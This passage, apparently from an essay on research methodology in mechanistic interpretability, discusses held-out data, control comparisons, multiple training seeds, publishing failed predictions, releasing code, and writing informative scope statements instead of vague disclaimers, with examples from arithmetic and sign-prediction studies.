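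Holding out data guards against lucky finds. This is easy for three-digit addition, because the numbers from 0 to 999 form a million ordered pairs. Natural errors are harder to collect. Agarwal and colleagues had to give one accurate model 4,050 determinant problems to get enough sign errors. Each held-out set gives only one clean test, so someone who changes the hypothesis after a failure needs a new set.

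Control comparisons usually require only extra runs of a trained model. They can expose false effects and correct the description of real ones. Agarwal and colleagues tested their intervention on right answers as well as wrong ones. In Llama, it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged but made correct minus signs wrong. The intervention therefore pushes against minus signs, whether they are right or wrong, so describing it as repairing errors would be misleading.

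Reporting how often a result occurs across seeds, with an uncertainty interval, turns a claim about one network into a claim about a training setup. In early tests by Ootani, one arithmetic task failed with all three seeds, but with ten seeds it succeeded three times. A typical training run of that very small model took 67 seconds, so ten runs take about 11 minutes. Most researchers could not train a large language model ten times.

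The frozen hypothesis also has to be worded so that it can apply to a new network. "Head 2 in layer 1 passes the carry" will probably fail after retraining, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. A better version is "some head passes the carry test", where one set of problems is used to find the head in each network and another to confirm it.

Varying the method shows whether a result depends on one kind of probe or ablation. This takes programming time, and any disagreement between methods may take even longer to explain. In Phi-4, a study that only located the sign would have looked like a success. The difference between locating the sign and changing it appeared only when researchers tried to change it.

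Publishing failures lets readers judge the successes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists cherry-picking among the field's problems. If a researcher tests 12 useless attention heads, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass. The post on the addition model doesn't report how many candidates failed, which makes those that passed harder to assess.

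A table of prediction outcomes takes little space. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists fourteen frozen predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had split results. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds a category for predictions whose measurement was invalid, and counts these as neither passes nor failures.

Releasing the weights, prompts, per-seed records and software environment lets other people check everything else. It comes last because it doesn't make a result truer, although it makes mistakes easier to find. The addition model's weights would take up about 2.4 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, so most of the work is making sure the code runs on a clean machine. That work is worth doing because over 90 percent of the projects Bai and colleagues checked had at least one reproducibility failure.

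On a small budget, a researcher should keep the frozen plan, the held-out data, one good control, the list of failures and the release, since none of these requires training another model. A second method can wait, and so can extra seeds if training is expensive. With only one seed, the claim has to be about one trained network, but it is still publishable. If training takes only a minute, the researcher should train more than one seed.

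### Two scope statements

A scope statement describes what a study tested and the limits of its evidence. It works best near the main claim, not at the end of an appendix. The following example would suit a paper on a project like the addition model, though the numbers of heads and test problems are invented.

> We studied one transformer with 599,296 parameters, which we trained to add three-digit numbers. We chose five attention heads using one set of problems and tested them on 2,000 new ones. Three heads changed the expected digit in both directions and left the other digits alone. The other two failed, and Appendix B gives their results. We did not retrain the model, so we do not know how often training produces such heads. We did not test other models, longer numbers or other ways of writing the problems. Other heads may be able to do the same work.

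If the researchers trained ten more networks and found such heads in eight, they could replace the sentence about retraining with "Heads that passed the same test appeared in 8 of 10 retrained models (95 percent interval: 49 to 94 percent)".

The code needs its own statement, at the top of the page that describes the repository, because people often find code without reading the paper:

> This research code repeats our paper's patching tests on the weights supplied here, using the package versions in the lock file. The head numbers apply only to those weights. We have not tested the code on any other model, and we do not maintain it. We have not validated it for safety decisions, so its output is not a sound basis for deciding whether an AI system is safe to train, release or keep running.

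The second-to-last sentence is deliberately plain, because readers could take "for research purposes only" as a comment about licensing, and someone building a monitor might reasonably consider that research.

### Informative limits and vague disclaimers

Many papers already end with a paragraph on limitations, but it often tells the reader very little. Results from earlier in the field show the difference:

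| Vague disclaimer | Informative limit |
|---|---|
| Our results may not generalize to other models. | The same intervention did almost nothing in Phi-4, where about 15 layers write the sign. |
| The circuit may be incomplete. | The hand-built IOI circuit reproduces only about 15 percent of GPT-2 small's errors. |
| Results may vary between training runs. | We trained one model, so as few as 5 percent of training runs might produce this mechanism. |

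The sentences on the left could go into almost any interpretability paper, while those on the right specify which use of the result is risky. From them, a reader can learn not to rely on the IOI circuit to predict GPT-2's mistakes, but can still use it to study how the model gets most sentences right.

An informative limit is also useful to the next researcher because, unlike "may not generalize", an experiment can show that it is wrong. If someone finds a different intervention that works in Phi-4, for example, the limit needs revising.

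Lin and Liu recognize that a required section on assumptions could fill up with boilerplate, and want reviewers to tell real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, which reviewers can do only if they have the time. A quick check is to ask what result would make the authors withdraw or narrow their claim. If the limitations section doesn't indicate one, it probably consists of disclaimers.

### Whether strict scoping stifles exploratory work

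Some researchers may object that rules like these suit a mature science, not a young field in which people are still finding out what to look for. Wang and colleagues didn't set out to find backup heads, and a plan fixed on the first day would not have included them. Careful authors may also be at a professional disadvantage, because a paper that claims to explain how transformers add will probably attract more readers than one about three heads in one small network.

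In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) accept part of this. They think the field benefited from starting out free-form but now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They want these standards to be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and a plan fixed in advance doesn't help if the test in it is bad.

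The objection is right about freezing too early, but it is much weaker against scoping, which restricts the wording of a result and leaves the researcher free to run any experiment. A researcher who finds an odd attention head can immediately publish it as an observation in one model. They need a frozen test only if they want to claim that the head does something on new inputs.

Labels can separate confirmatory from exploratory work within one paper. *Readable Is Not Steerable* marks each result as confirmatory if the researchers fixed the rule in advance, and as post hoc if they chose the analysis after seeing the results. Before each exploratory stage, they also wrote down what they expected to find and how likely they thought it was. The plan for *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* went through seven versions, and the researchers kept the full text of each, so readers can see which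 predictions came before which data.

Authors who word their claims carefully will sometimes lose attention to authors who don't. Journals and conferences could reduce this disadvantage by accepting replications and reports of failed predictions, and Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for results too small to fill a paper.
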